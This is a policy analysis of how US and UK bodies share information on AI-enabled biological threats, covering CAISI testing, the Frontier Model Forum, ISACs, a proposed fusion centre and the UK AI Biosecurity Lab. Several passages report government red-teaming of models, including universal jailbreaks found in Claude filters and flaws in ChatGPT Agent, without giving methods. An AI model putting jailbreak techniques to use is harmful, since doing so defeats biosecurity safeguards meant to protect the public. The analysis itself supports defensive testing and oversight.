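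*Standards for unacceptable answers* would have set questions to ask a language model and thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop found it unclear what this would involve. Commerce Department officials circulated draft guidance on misuse of AI models in 2024 and early 2025, but it was voluntary and set no thresholds. Each company, including Anthropic and OpenAI, still chooses its own.

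The office suggested criteria for excluding sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to the ability to cause disease, from public databases that AI could train on. Callahan said she was more concerned about what went into a model than about whether it was open-source. Some developers have since chosen to leave such data out. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, omitted viruses that infect people, other animals and plants from the training data for its Evo 2 biology model. That choice applies only to Evo 2, and other developers can decide differently.

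Finally, the office wanted *graded release* of source code and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer might publish a biological tool's code but give the weights only to registered laboratories. Within six weeks, another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, advised the government to monitor openly released weights but not restrict them for the time being. The Trump administration went further in 2025 and encouraged open release.

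The many smaller proposals include having sellers of high-risk tools check who their customers are and having biological laboratories appoint someone to monitor the step where digital designs become physical material. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* adds oversight of laboratories that customers operate remotely. Agencies would also include AI in their regular threat briefings for state and local officials.

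None of the recommendations was binding. DHS planned to pursue them through existing coordination groups and White House efforts, so they depended on continued White House interest. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The proposal that most clearly survived was the office's call for a standard framework for outside testing before release, which another agency had already begun to carry out. In August 2024, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

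### The AI Safety and Security Board

The report named a new DHS advisory board as one way to share information. The board was created to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport, and had 22 members, according to *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors* (Barr, 2024). They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, the chief executives of an airline and an oil company, the governor of Maryland and several civil rights leaders, but no biologists.

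The board's main product was a voluntary framework, published in November 2024, on how AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators should divide responsibility for safety. On the day Trump revoked the order that had created the board, the acting head of DHS ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. The loss for biology was modest, because the board had no channel for specialists to share information with each other. Chief executives who meet every few months can commit their companies to sharing information, but the specialists have to do it.

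### How the CWMD Office closed

The office was already in legal difficulty when its AI report came out. Its authorisation needed renewal in 2023, but procedural objections from Senator Rand Paul held this up, according to Talking Points Memo. In May 2025 the administration asked Congress to eliminate the office and distribute its programmes around DHS. A bill that Representative Andy Ogles introduced in February 2026 would have kept the office authorised until 28 February 2027, according to congress.wiki's *Preserving Counterterrorism Capabilities Act of 2026* (2026), but it made no recorded progress after that.

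DHS needed Congress's agreement to close the office because spending acts since 2007 have barred the department from using its general power to reorganise itself without permission. *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (Painter, 2026) explains that Section 513 of the 2026 act, Public Law 119-86, made an exception so that the department could dismantle this one office. The act became law on 30 April. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* lists where the money went, about $374 million in all, compared with the office's $409 million the year before.

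| Function | New home within DHS | 2026 funding |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN risk assessment, planning of detection systems, National Biosurveillance Integration Center | Office of the Secretary | $57 million |
| Training, exercises, mission support, city and biological support programmes | Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | $217 million |
| Research, forensics and new detectors | Science and Technology Directorate | $54 million |
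| Large radiation detectors and their support | Customs and Border Protection | $40 million |
| Portable detectors | The agencies that use them | $6 million |

None of these budget lines mentions AI. The work closest to the 2024 report, assessing CBRN risk, went to the Office of the Secretary.

In *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle 2026), chemical security blogger Patrick Coyle approves of some of the transfers, because customs officers use the radiation detectors and FEMA already runs much of the department's training. But he expects the work to lose influence within the department now that a civil service coordinator has replaced an assistant secretary. He also wants Congress to rewrite the statute, which still provides for the office. Coyle learned of the change from a LinkedIn post by a training manager whose group had moved to FEMA.

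The functions may soon move again. The administration's proposed 2027 budget would create an office within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that protects civilian networks and infrastructure, to take over the old office's strategy, risk assessment and threat analysis, along with the biosurveillance centre. According to AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs*, the same budget would cut 867 positions at CISA and provide no funding for its chemical security, intelligence or stakeholder engagement lines. CISA would therefore take on analysis of chemical and biological threats while losing its own chemical specialists and the staff who deal with outsiders.

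### Who does what in late 2026

| Job | Who does it for AI and biology | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Convening | CAISI on testing, the White House on policy | No regular forum that includes academics |
| Supplying threat knowledge | Intelligence agencies and the Energy Department's laboratories | No published duty to brief companies on biology |
| Testing | CAISI, with help from other agencies | Companies take part by choice |
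| Setting standards | CAISI on good practice, companies on thresholds | No federal limit |
| Receiving reports | The FBI, for suspected crimes | No dedicated federal channel for AI companies |
| Enforcing | The FBI and federal prosecutors, against people who make weapons | No federal licence that a developer could lose |

CAISI has the clearest position because the Commerce Secretary has named it industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed for these tests. CAISI has little threat intelligence of its own, so it convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group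 of experts from across government who advise on AI and national security and can join the tests. The taskforce began in 2024 with members from the Energy and Defense departments, DHS, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health, among others.

The Energy Department is the most natural source of knowledge for biological tests. Its national laboratories employ biologists and weapons specialists, many of whom hold clearances, and have secure buildings and computers. The NSA, which breaks and protects codes and computer systems, leads on hacking. CISA's AI work also concerns computer security, at least until Congress decides on the 2027 proposal. The FBI investigates people suspected of making biological weapons but doesn't test AI models or set limits on them.

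The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported in August 2026 that fears of AI-enabled biological attacks were leading the administration to revive biosecurity work it had earlier cut. The administration's formal instructions to agencies that summer were mostly about other things.

### The June 2026 order and memorandum

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director, after consulting others, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate.

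Developers can then join a voluntary framework. A company may ask the government whether a model it is building would qualify. If so, the company can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Under the order, none of this authorizes compulsory licensing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government finished the framework in August but had not published it a month later.

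The benchmarking covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was outstanding at virology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify, however dangerous its advice. The strongest general-purpose models tend to be good at both, so officials will often have access to a model that is also worth testing for biological risks. They could ask its developer for permission to run those tests during the 30 days, but the order doesn't assign anyone to ask.

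Three days later Trump signed NSPM-11, the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). Most of it is about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. It also orders the War Department (the renamed Defense Department), the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days. These may involve sharing threat intelligence, testing models together and helping to vet staff. A biological partnership would need all three, but the stated purpose of these partnerships is to protect American AI technology, including from rivals who copy a model by training on its answers.

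The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year, including for testing and for sharing threat intelligence. A company in dispute with the administration could therefore keep exchanging warnings under its contract, but only if an agency head approves a waiver and reports it to the White House.

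President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, directed the Energy Department, DHS and the AI Safety Institute to plan classified tests of whether AI models could worsen chemical and biological threats. It also directed the Energy Department to start a pilot project with the necessary experts and facilities. Those instructions lapsed when Trump rescinded the memorandum and replaced it with NSPM-11, whose public text does not mention biology. CAISI can still test for biological risk because its directions from the Commerce Secretary include biosecurity, but those directions don't oblige intelligence agencies to help.

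The administration does not appear to have extended the June order to biology. It could have done so without announcing it, because NSPM-11 called for a classified annex within 90 days and the testing framework was still unpublished in September. If it did, companies and universities can't organise their work around the change until they see it.

### A security agency or a standards body

Those who want a security agency in charge can argue that it already has the secrets, the cleared staff and the secure rooms. An agency that knows how weapons programmes failed can test a model on those problems. It also has influence within government. BGR notes that the drafters of the June order added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult only after the May draft. In the signed version, the NSA's director still decides which models qualify, with Commerce as an adviser.

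This arrangement suits hacking better than biology. The NSA employs many of the best hackers in the US, but no intelligence agency employs a comparable share of the country's virologists. Most virologists work in universities, hospitals and drug companies, so a secret process would exclude many of the people best able to judge whether a model's answer would work.

Security agencies also have interests of their own. The NSA has at times kept software flaws secret in order to use them, and in 2017 criminals and foreign states exploited one that had leaked. The parallel is inexact, because the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. But if a military or intelligence agency secretly tested how well AI could help make such weapons, other governments might suspect it of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Tests by a civilian body that published an outline of its methods would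 be easier to defend.

Part of the case for a standards body like CAISI is that it can't fine companies, so they risk less by showing it embarrassing results. It can also publish guidance, invite criticism and work with similar institutes abroad. But it depends on other agencies for threat knowledge, and much of its position rests on a cabinet secretary's decision, which a successor could reverse. A statute would make that position more secure, though the CWMD Office closed despite having one.

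Britain has tried to combine the two. Its AI Security Institute belongs to the science ministry and deals directly with AI companies, but it works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which has long experience of chemical and biological weapons. In the American equivalent, CAISI would deal with the companies, and the Energy Department's laboratories would be required to supply the threat knowledge. That seems the best division for biology, because CAISI already has the companies' trust and access to their models, while the laboratories have biologists with security clearances but are not an intelligence service. Most of the parts of this arrangement exist, but no public document since the end of Memorandum 25 obliges the laboratories to provide this help. Some people would prefer a single fusion centre, where several agencies and perhaps companies would combine their information.

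Neither arrangement replaces the CWMD Office's work outside Washington. CAISI works with AI developers and federal experts. A county health officer or university safety manager who hears something worrying now has a coordinator at headquarters instead of a familiar contact.

### Voluntary or binding standards

Callahan's office deliberately chose voluntary measures. She told Nover that DHS was not seeking new powers "in the first instance", and that her boss, Alejandro Mayorkas, thought regulation could be backward-looking and too slow for the technology. Existing laws on exports, intellectual property and crime already gave the government some leverage. She added that a company that broke its voluntary promises might face civil penalties, presumably because consumer law forbids firms from misleading the public.

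Under the voluntary approach, companies have let CAISI test unreleased models with the safeguards off. They might allow less access if any finding could become evidence against them. A binding rule could also discourage companies from looking for dangerous results, since they would have to act on any they found. Legislators could require the tests as well, but they would then have to define them, and testing methods change every few months.

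In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (2026), Raj Panjabi argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that the country needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. The differences between companies support his argument. DHS found in 2024 that varied approaches to safety were themselves a source of risk, and xAI still says in its framework only that it "may" share its findings. A careful developer also takes on burdens that a careless competitor avoids. The government did not publish its August framework, so outsiders couldn't check whether anyone was following it.

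The United States briefly had a stronger requirement. Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct industry for national defence, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. The order set the computing threshold for reporting a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule for regular reporting, but it had not completed the rule when Trump revoked the order. Proposals for new laws have multiplied since. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study of biological security by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), includes an appendix of about 15 pages on proposals that cover biosecurity and AI.

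A law could give companies a few duties without specifying the technical details. It could require a developer to tell CAISI when one of its models reaches the company's own danger threshold, or when the company can no longer rule that out, and to give CAISI access to the model for testing. Officials could apply this rule without an agreed measure of uplift. It would already have applied to Anthropic, which has treated its strongest models as over its lower threshold since 2025. But a company could avoid the duty by setting its threshold higher, so CAISI would need the power to reject thresholds that were plainly too lax. That power would make CAISI a regulator, and companies might then become more guarded with it.

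## Choosing the institution that carries the information

A company that is guarded with a regulator may still talk to its rivals, to a testing agency or to an outside body that has no power over it. The best channel depends on what the company has to pass on. For example, at least three pieces of knowledge relate to the yeast study. The conclusion, that AI helps most when an experiment has stalled, can go to almost anyone. The transcripts of the model's advice should go only to a few vetted scientists and engineers. The report about militants who stopped at a similar point can go only to people with security clearances. No existing institution can get all three to everyone who could use them, so people who want a better one have to decide who would belong to it, pay for it and run it.

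### One company and one agency

The simplest arrangement is a deal between a company and a single government body, such as CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute. Only two parties have to agree on what they exchange, and an agency with cleared staff can run a secret test and give the company a reworded version of the result.

These deals have produced the clearest results of any institutional model. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI gave the British institute's staff deep access to GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, including versions without safeguards, and they repeatedly attacked the biosecurity protections. The British and American institutes also attacked the filters on two Claude models. They found "universal jailbreaks", ways of asking that defeat the safeguards for almost any request, and Anthropic changed the filters' design in response. When CAISI found two security flaws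 in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Companies and government agencies can also simply talk to each other. In a May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026), a safety body founded by leading developers, notes that a company may tell an agency about a new ability, an emerging threat or early findings from its own red team. These conversations are voluntary, and the company and agency decide together what is worth discussing.

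Either party can also stop cooperating. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to British testers, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review such models in future.

Knowledge also tends to stay with whoever receives it first. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. A university virologist usually has to wait for whatever it publishes. Separate agreements also multiply quickly. If six developers each wanted one with CAISI, the Energy Department, the NSA and the FBI, they would have to negotiate 24, whereas a shared body would need only ten members, the six developers and the four agencies.

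### What the companies tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum, launched in July 2023, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all six signed a voluntary agreement to exchange sensitive information about their models. *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of this information. The first is flaws, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data. The second is threats to the models, such as a group trying to break into or manipulate them. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as abilities that could help someone develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.

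A company could therefore tell the other five what it learned from the yeast study, and perhaps show them the transcripts. It is less clear that the agreement covers the customer who spends three weeks asking about a failing cell culture, because his questions are neither an attack on the model nor a property of it. The agreement is also between companies, so officials and academics do not see the information shared under it.

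The Frontier Model Forum says the arrangement works. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop material on handling dual-use biological questions, including guidance on what models should answer and data for testing them. But the Forum does not say how many exchanges have taken place, how many concerned biology or what any company changed as a result. No outside party has publicly audited the arrangement.

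Some of the Frontier Model Forum's other work is easier to check. Its *Latest from the FMF* describes about 1,000 test questions on bacterial threats, which the Forum paid for and then held back until reviewers had considered the information hazards. The Forum is also funding a laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, puts its spending on AI security research and evaluations at more than $10 million.

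The Frontier Model Forum deliberately keeps its membership narrow. According to its *Membership*, applicants must prove that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and that they take safety seriously. xAI, whose safety framework commits it to little sharing, is not a member, and neither are the small laboratories that give away biological design tools. The members are therefore mostly companies that would probably warn each other anyway. The Forum plans to test sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, which would help with xAI but not with the design tools.

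In June 2026 Meserole told a House subcommittee that officials should strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, because building on trusted relationships would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch" (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He has an interest in this, since his organisation is one of the existing channels, but new institutions are slow to win trust. However, he was discussing cyber security, where companies and agencies have exchanged warnings for decades, and there is much less to build on in biology.

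### ISACs for biology and for AI

The bioeconomy already has an ISAC, BIO-ISAC, a non-profit founded in 2021 to protect the life sciences from hackers. Its members work in agriculture, biology, medical devices and national security research. Through it, they can exchange information confidentially and report flaws in technology such as networked laboratory equipment. When H5N1 bird flu reached American dairy cattle in 2024, BIO-ISAC collected early information from agricultural companies, examined the related cyber risks and arranged closed briefings for agencies and industry. *A Biosurveillance Ecosystem for Food Safety and National Resilience*, by Sachs, Bowman-Zatzkin and Norton, describes this work; Bowman-Zatzkin co-founded BIO-ISAC.

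Sachs and colleagues want BIO-ISAC to grow into an early-warning network for outbreaks, with AI helping to find patterns in data from wastewater tests, soil probes and sequenced genomes. They do not propose that BIO-ISAC judge what chatbots tell people, but it could be useful for that because it is one of the few bodies with existing contacts in the White House, law enforcement and laboratories.

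The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told DHS, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to set up an AI-ISAC. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. In February 2026 a draft memorandum was circulating among agencies, and Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said there was no timeline. He wanted to get the design right so that companies would not feel they had to form a parallel group. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) adds that officials were also worried about duplicating what the companies already had.

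IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues against creating a new body. In 2013 IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, created a special interest group that grew into the ISAC for food and agriculture. An AI group could start in the same way and become independent only if it attracted enough members.

Neither version would do much for biology as things stand. The AI-ISAC is meant to spread warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure, and these would probably cover phishing, malware and flaws in models. Such warnings are most useful when thousands of people read them, but the yeast transcripts become more dangerous with every reader. CISA, the likely host, is also losing influence. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that the agency had been absent from public discussion of the administration's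 main new AI group.

### A fusion centre for classified threats

None of these shared bodies gives an AI company's engineers regular access to intelligence. Hersman argues that the bodies lack the legal powers, secure computers and cleared staff to do so. In July 2026 she proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center to fill the gap. Companies and government would govern it together, and it would begin with biology.

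A company might send the centre a pattern of suspicious requests, high-risk prompts and answers, or a worrying test result. Analysts would compare the material with intelligence on weapons programmes and terrorists, then write an assessment that the company could use to adjust its filters. The centre would also run classified tests of models, advise whether dual-use data was safe to release, and pass on warnings in a crisis.

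Hersman expects few people to see classified information. Clearing company staff is slow and only US citizens would qualify, so a small core of experts would hold clearances and some others would get one-off briefings on a single sensitive subject. Everyone else would rely on tear lines (versions of reports with the most sensitive details removed) and on agencies lowering the classification of reports as they aged. She considers it unrealistic to share sensitive information widely inside companies that employ many foreign nationals.

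To win the companies' trust, she would bar the government from punishing them over information they share. The centre would not collect foreign intelligence or enforce the law. Companies would not hand over trade secrets or logs that identify users. Her model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines terrorism intelligence from many agencies under legal rules that protect information about Americans.

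Hersman does not estimate what the centre would cost. Companies and government would share the costs, partly through secondments, and companies could count some of their existing safety spending towards their share. Secondments would also get around the gap between government and industry pay. The British institute pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and The Star reports that many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. For work with foreign partners, she prefers links between national bodies, starting with CAISI and the British institute, because a joint centre would take too long to negotiate.

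Hersman summarises related proposals from other groups. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wants a "federal fusion point for AI risk information" and a reserve corps of vetted experts that the government could call up. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, at Georgetown University, argues for sharing national security intelligence with frontier developers. The Center for a New American Security recommends that the government share more information with the AI industry in general. An existing agency could in principle carry out any of these proposals, whereas Hersman wants a standing body with its own secure rooms and computers.

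Her limit on user data is good for privacy but would weaken the centre at the task it is most needed for. Suppose the cell-culture customer's AI company reports his questions without his name. The analysts can see that somebody is stuck on a worrying problem, but they can't match him to the DNA order or to the militants' recruit. They would need a lawful way to ask the company who he is.

The bar on law enforcement raises a similar problem. A company is unlikely to object if its report leads to the arrest of a customer who is growing a pathogen, but it fears that the report will be used as evidence of its own negligence. The bar should therefore protect the company that reports and not the person it reports. Hersman's outline does not distinguish between the two.

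She also says little about university biologists and nothing about the firms that make DNA. The cleared core could include a few virologists, but the governing group would consist of companies and officials. She doesn't specify where the centre would be housed. Putting it in one of the Energy Department's laboratories would be cheaper and quicker than creating a new agency, though the White House or Congress would still have to order it.

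### The White House task force

Hersman hoped to use the 120 days that NSPM-11 gave agencies to form partnerships with AI companies. That period ended in early October 2026, and no biological fusion centre appears to have resulted. The next day, President Trump instead announced a task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads it and that it answers to the President and his chief of staff.

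The task force has some of what a fusion centre needs. Its chair oversees the intelligence agencies, and one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, is to build a system through which AI laboratories give early warning of breaches, jailbreaks and other problems. Members have also asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risk that will cover biosecurity (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the group has only until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI, and biology is so far only one part of that report.

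It also lacks Hersman's firewall. Its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court, and one of its subcommittees deals with law enforcement. In October its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. A month later their tone was softer, at least towards banks, energy companies and emergency services. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that members discussed how such operators could disclose attacks without worrying about legal consequences. AI companies have reason to want the same assurance before they volunteer embarrassing information about biological threats.

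### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) calls the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation. The government is contributing £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million and Anthropic up to £100 million, both in credits and access to their models rather than cash, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026).

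The Lab will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. It is mainly a research organisation, and nobody has asked it to collect warnings or to judge whether a model is dangerous. Its partners matter more for information sharing. They include Google DeepMind, the biological AI company Basecamp Research, Britain's human and animal health agencies, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. AI engineers, academic biologists and government scientists will work on the same problems, and so will learn whom to ring when something looks wrong.

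An independent body can also hire people a secret agency could not. A Brazilian virologist with no British clearance could presumably work on vaccine design at the Lab, and a vetted group there could read the yeast transcripts. The militants' file would have to stay with the defence laboratory, whose staff could turn it into a research question without revealing its source. The Cabinet Office has not said whether the Lab will handle classified material. It has promised a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities, with details to follow.

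### Forums of experts

Expert forums are lighter still. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, runs the AIxBio Global Forum. Nikki Teran, writing for NTI, describes two online working groups, apparently in autumn 2024, that drew more than 50 experts from AI companies, universities and biosecurity organisations. The group on safeguards for biological design tools discussed a project to standardise the tools' usage records, so that a DNA supplier could get some idea of a customer's intentions. The other group called for standard tests of models and ways for third parties to share them.

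RAND and NTI held a smaller workshop in Paris on 11 February 2025, alongside an international AI summit. About 25 people from government, industry and research filled in questionnaires, then discussed risk thresholds, research priorities and ways to collaborate. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted AI and biosecurity specialists to share information in ways that protect privacy. Participants also favoured "if–then" rules, under which a specific test result triggers a response agreed in advance. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* lists eight proposals from the workshop, including flexible "coalitions of the willing" and contact points at bodies such as the WHO.

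A forum costs little and can include foreigners, critics and people from small laboratories. It suits the general conclusion of the yeast study but not the transcripts, because the organisers can't control what 50 people do with them afterwards. Forums also have no staff on duty when a warning arrives on a Saturday night. They do help people develop a shared vocabulary and personal contacts, which the other types of institution need but seldom create quickly.

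### The record of cyber threat sharing

Nobody has run any of these models for biology long enough to measure how well it works, but computer security has a longer record. A 2015 law required DHS to run what became Automated Indicator Sharing, a system through which companies and agencies exchange technical signs of an attack, such as the internet address of a hacker's server.

In 2024 the department's inspector general found that the system had shrunk sharply. The Record reported that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators they shared fell by 93 per cent. Because the number of indicators fell much more than the 56 per cent drop in participants, either a few heavy contributors had supplied most of the indicators and then left, or the participants who stayed had almost stopped contributing.

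Neglect was part of the explanation, as CISA, which ran the system, had no strategy for recruiting or keeping contributors. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* adds that the agency partly blamed a federal partner that had stopped sharing. The Washington Times (2024) attributes the programme's troubles to security concerns involving CISA. The auditors also found that information about the programme's funding was missing.

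Earlier audits had pointed to weaknesses. The DHS inspector general's office (DHS OIG, 2020) attributed limited progress on the quality of information to too few participants sharing indicators, late standards and a shortage of staff. DHS OIG (2022) found that membership had grown in 2019 and 2020, by more than 15 per cent among federal bodies and 13 per cent among others, but that the information had not become much better. Membership was a poor measure of the system's health, since it suggested the system was doing well just before it collapsed. By September 2025 CISA was meeting the law's requirements but still had no final plan for the system's future, according to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The law is due to lapse on 11 December 2026.

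The volume figures are the least applicable to biology. Computers can exchange thousands of indicators a day, and a recipient can check each one against its own network. A biological channel might carry five messages a year, an expert would have to interpret each one, and a drop from five to two could be a good sign. Meserole's advice to favour "signal rather than volume" was about cyber security, but it fits biology even better.

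The causes of the decline apply much better to a biological channel. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, so it would depend on a few contributors from the start, and losing Anthropic or OpenAI could ruin it. So few members should be easier to recruit than hundreds, but somebody still has to keep them interested by telling them what happened to the information they sent. Security also matters more, because nobody can take back a leaked transcript.

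### When companies pay

Companies fund or equip several of these bodies, partly because they have the money and the models. How much this matters depends on the body's job. Member fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, and its *Our mission* states that representatives of the member companies make up its board. This arrangement is tolerable when the companies are warning each other about jailbreaks, since they are also the readers. It would be a serious defect if the Forum judged whether a member's model was safe to release. The Forum's policy against lobbying limits its political influence but does not make it independent of its six member companies.

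The British Lab has a subtler problem with the credits it gets from companies. It can spend them only with the company that gave them, so they are worth less to it than cash. They also cost the company less than their list price. A scientist who builds two years of work around one company's model will hesitate to criticise that company, especially if it can change the terms of access. Anthropic refused to submit a model to British testers only six weeks before it made its promise to the Lab. The risk is smaller while the Lab works only on vaccines and outbreak detection. If ministers later ask it to assess its sponsors' models, they should first replace the credits with public money or a common fund that no single company controls.

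Some organisations already have safeguards against conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded Britain's AI Security Institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake to avoid a conflict. SecureBio, a non-profit that helps build biological tests for AI models, also has a disease-detection team that receives money from the OpenAI Foundation, a large shareholder in OpenAI. SecureBio's AI and disease-detection teams have separate leaders and budgets, and the AI team has published a conflict-of-interest policy.

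Such rules deal well with open pressure, but they can't stop people from softening a finding in the hope of another grant. Outside funding and outside readers do more to prevent this. The British government wants philanthropists to contribute to the Lab alongside taxpayers, which would make the loss of any one sponsor easier to absorb. The government could also let the scientific advisory committee publish its own view of the Lab's work, so that a sponsor who disliked a result would have to persuade more than one group to suppress it.

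### The models side by side

| Model | Who belongs | Who sees what | Classified material | Who pays | Who governs | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company–agency agreement | One developer, one agency | The two parties, and others they choose | Possible on the agency's side | Mostly each side for itself | The two parties | Better filters, quick fixes |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large developers | Members only | No | Members' fees | Members' representatives | Shared jailbreaks and biological guidance, by its own account |
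| BIO-ISAC | Life science and security organisations | Members, with briefings for agencies | Not its main purpose | Non-profit funds | Its own leadership | Closed H5N1 briefings |
| AI-ISAC (planned) | AI companies and infrastructure operators | Probably a wide membership | Undecided | Undecided | DHS in the lead | None by February 2026 |
| AI Threat Fusion Center (proposed) | Agencies and frontier developers | Cleared core, with reworded versions for others | Yes | Companies and government | Companies and government | None |
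| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | AI and biology researchers, with public and private partners | Not yet public | Not yet public | Government cash, company credits and access | Independent non-profit with scientific advisers | None, announced in October 2026 |
| Expert forum | Invited specialists from many countries | Everyone in the room | No | Mainly the host and its donors | The host | Shared priorities and contacts |

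## Settling the law, the clearances and foreign access

Lawyers will have to approve what is shared, whichever institution carries it. Suppose an AI company wants a virologist in Brazil to judge transcripts in which its model, with the safeguards off, answers questions about a dangerous virus. The company's lawyer can name several laws that sending the transcripts might break but none that requires sending them, so her safest advice is to keep them. Hersman thinks fear of penalties under export law has this effect on AI companies in general, making "non-disclosure, rather than information sharing, the safer course".

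### The laws that discourage sharing

The lawyer will probably worry most about export controls. The transcripts are unpublished and may contain technical information about a listed pathogen, so the company may need a licence before the Brazilian can see them. (The yeast transcripts would probably escape, because brewing yeast is not on the list.)

The company can apply for a licence, but this is awkward when the readers live in several countries, as the 2012 flu papers showed. The rules are looser for Britain and other members of the Australia Group, an informal club of governments that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological goods, but Brazil and China are not members. The Commerce Department could help by issuing one standing licence for a named group of vetted readers. Hersman would protect companies from export penalties if they shared through an approved body, though she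 expects Congress may have to change the law first.

Researchers also fear breaking the laws against biological weapons. US law makes it a crime to develop, transfer or possess a pathogen for use as a weapon, or to help a foreign state or any organisation do so, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Another US statute makes it a crime to share information about making weapons of mass destruction, but only if the person sharing it intends it to further a violent crime or knows that the recipient does. Both laws depend on purpose, and the first allows genuine research and protective work, so an honest evaluator runs little risk of conviction. British law is stricter, because under the Terrorism Act 2000 merely collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist can be an offence unless the collector has a reasonable excuse.

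An investigation can damage a career even if it never reaches court. Researchers would be safer if, before starting, they agreed a written protocol with the relevant agency that set out the defensive purpose, the material and the readers. A letter from the Justice Department confirming that it saw no offence in the plan would be better still.

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and private meetings between the largest AI developers are bound to attract suspicion. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission addressed the same worry about companies sharing computer security information in a joint policy statement in April 2014. They reasoned that warnings about hackers are usually technical and reveal little about prices, costs or business plans, so companies that share them properly are unlikely to break the law.

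That reasoning applies well to a warning about a jailbreak. It applies less well to test results, which can reveal what a rival is about to launch. It hardly applies if the companies go on to agree not to release any model that scores above a certain level on biological tests, because that is an agreement to limit what they sell, even if the motive is good.

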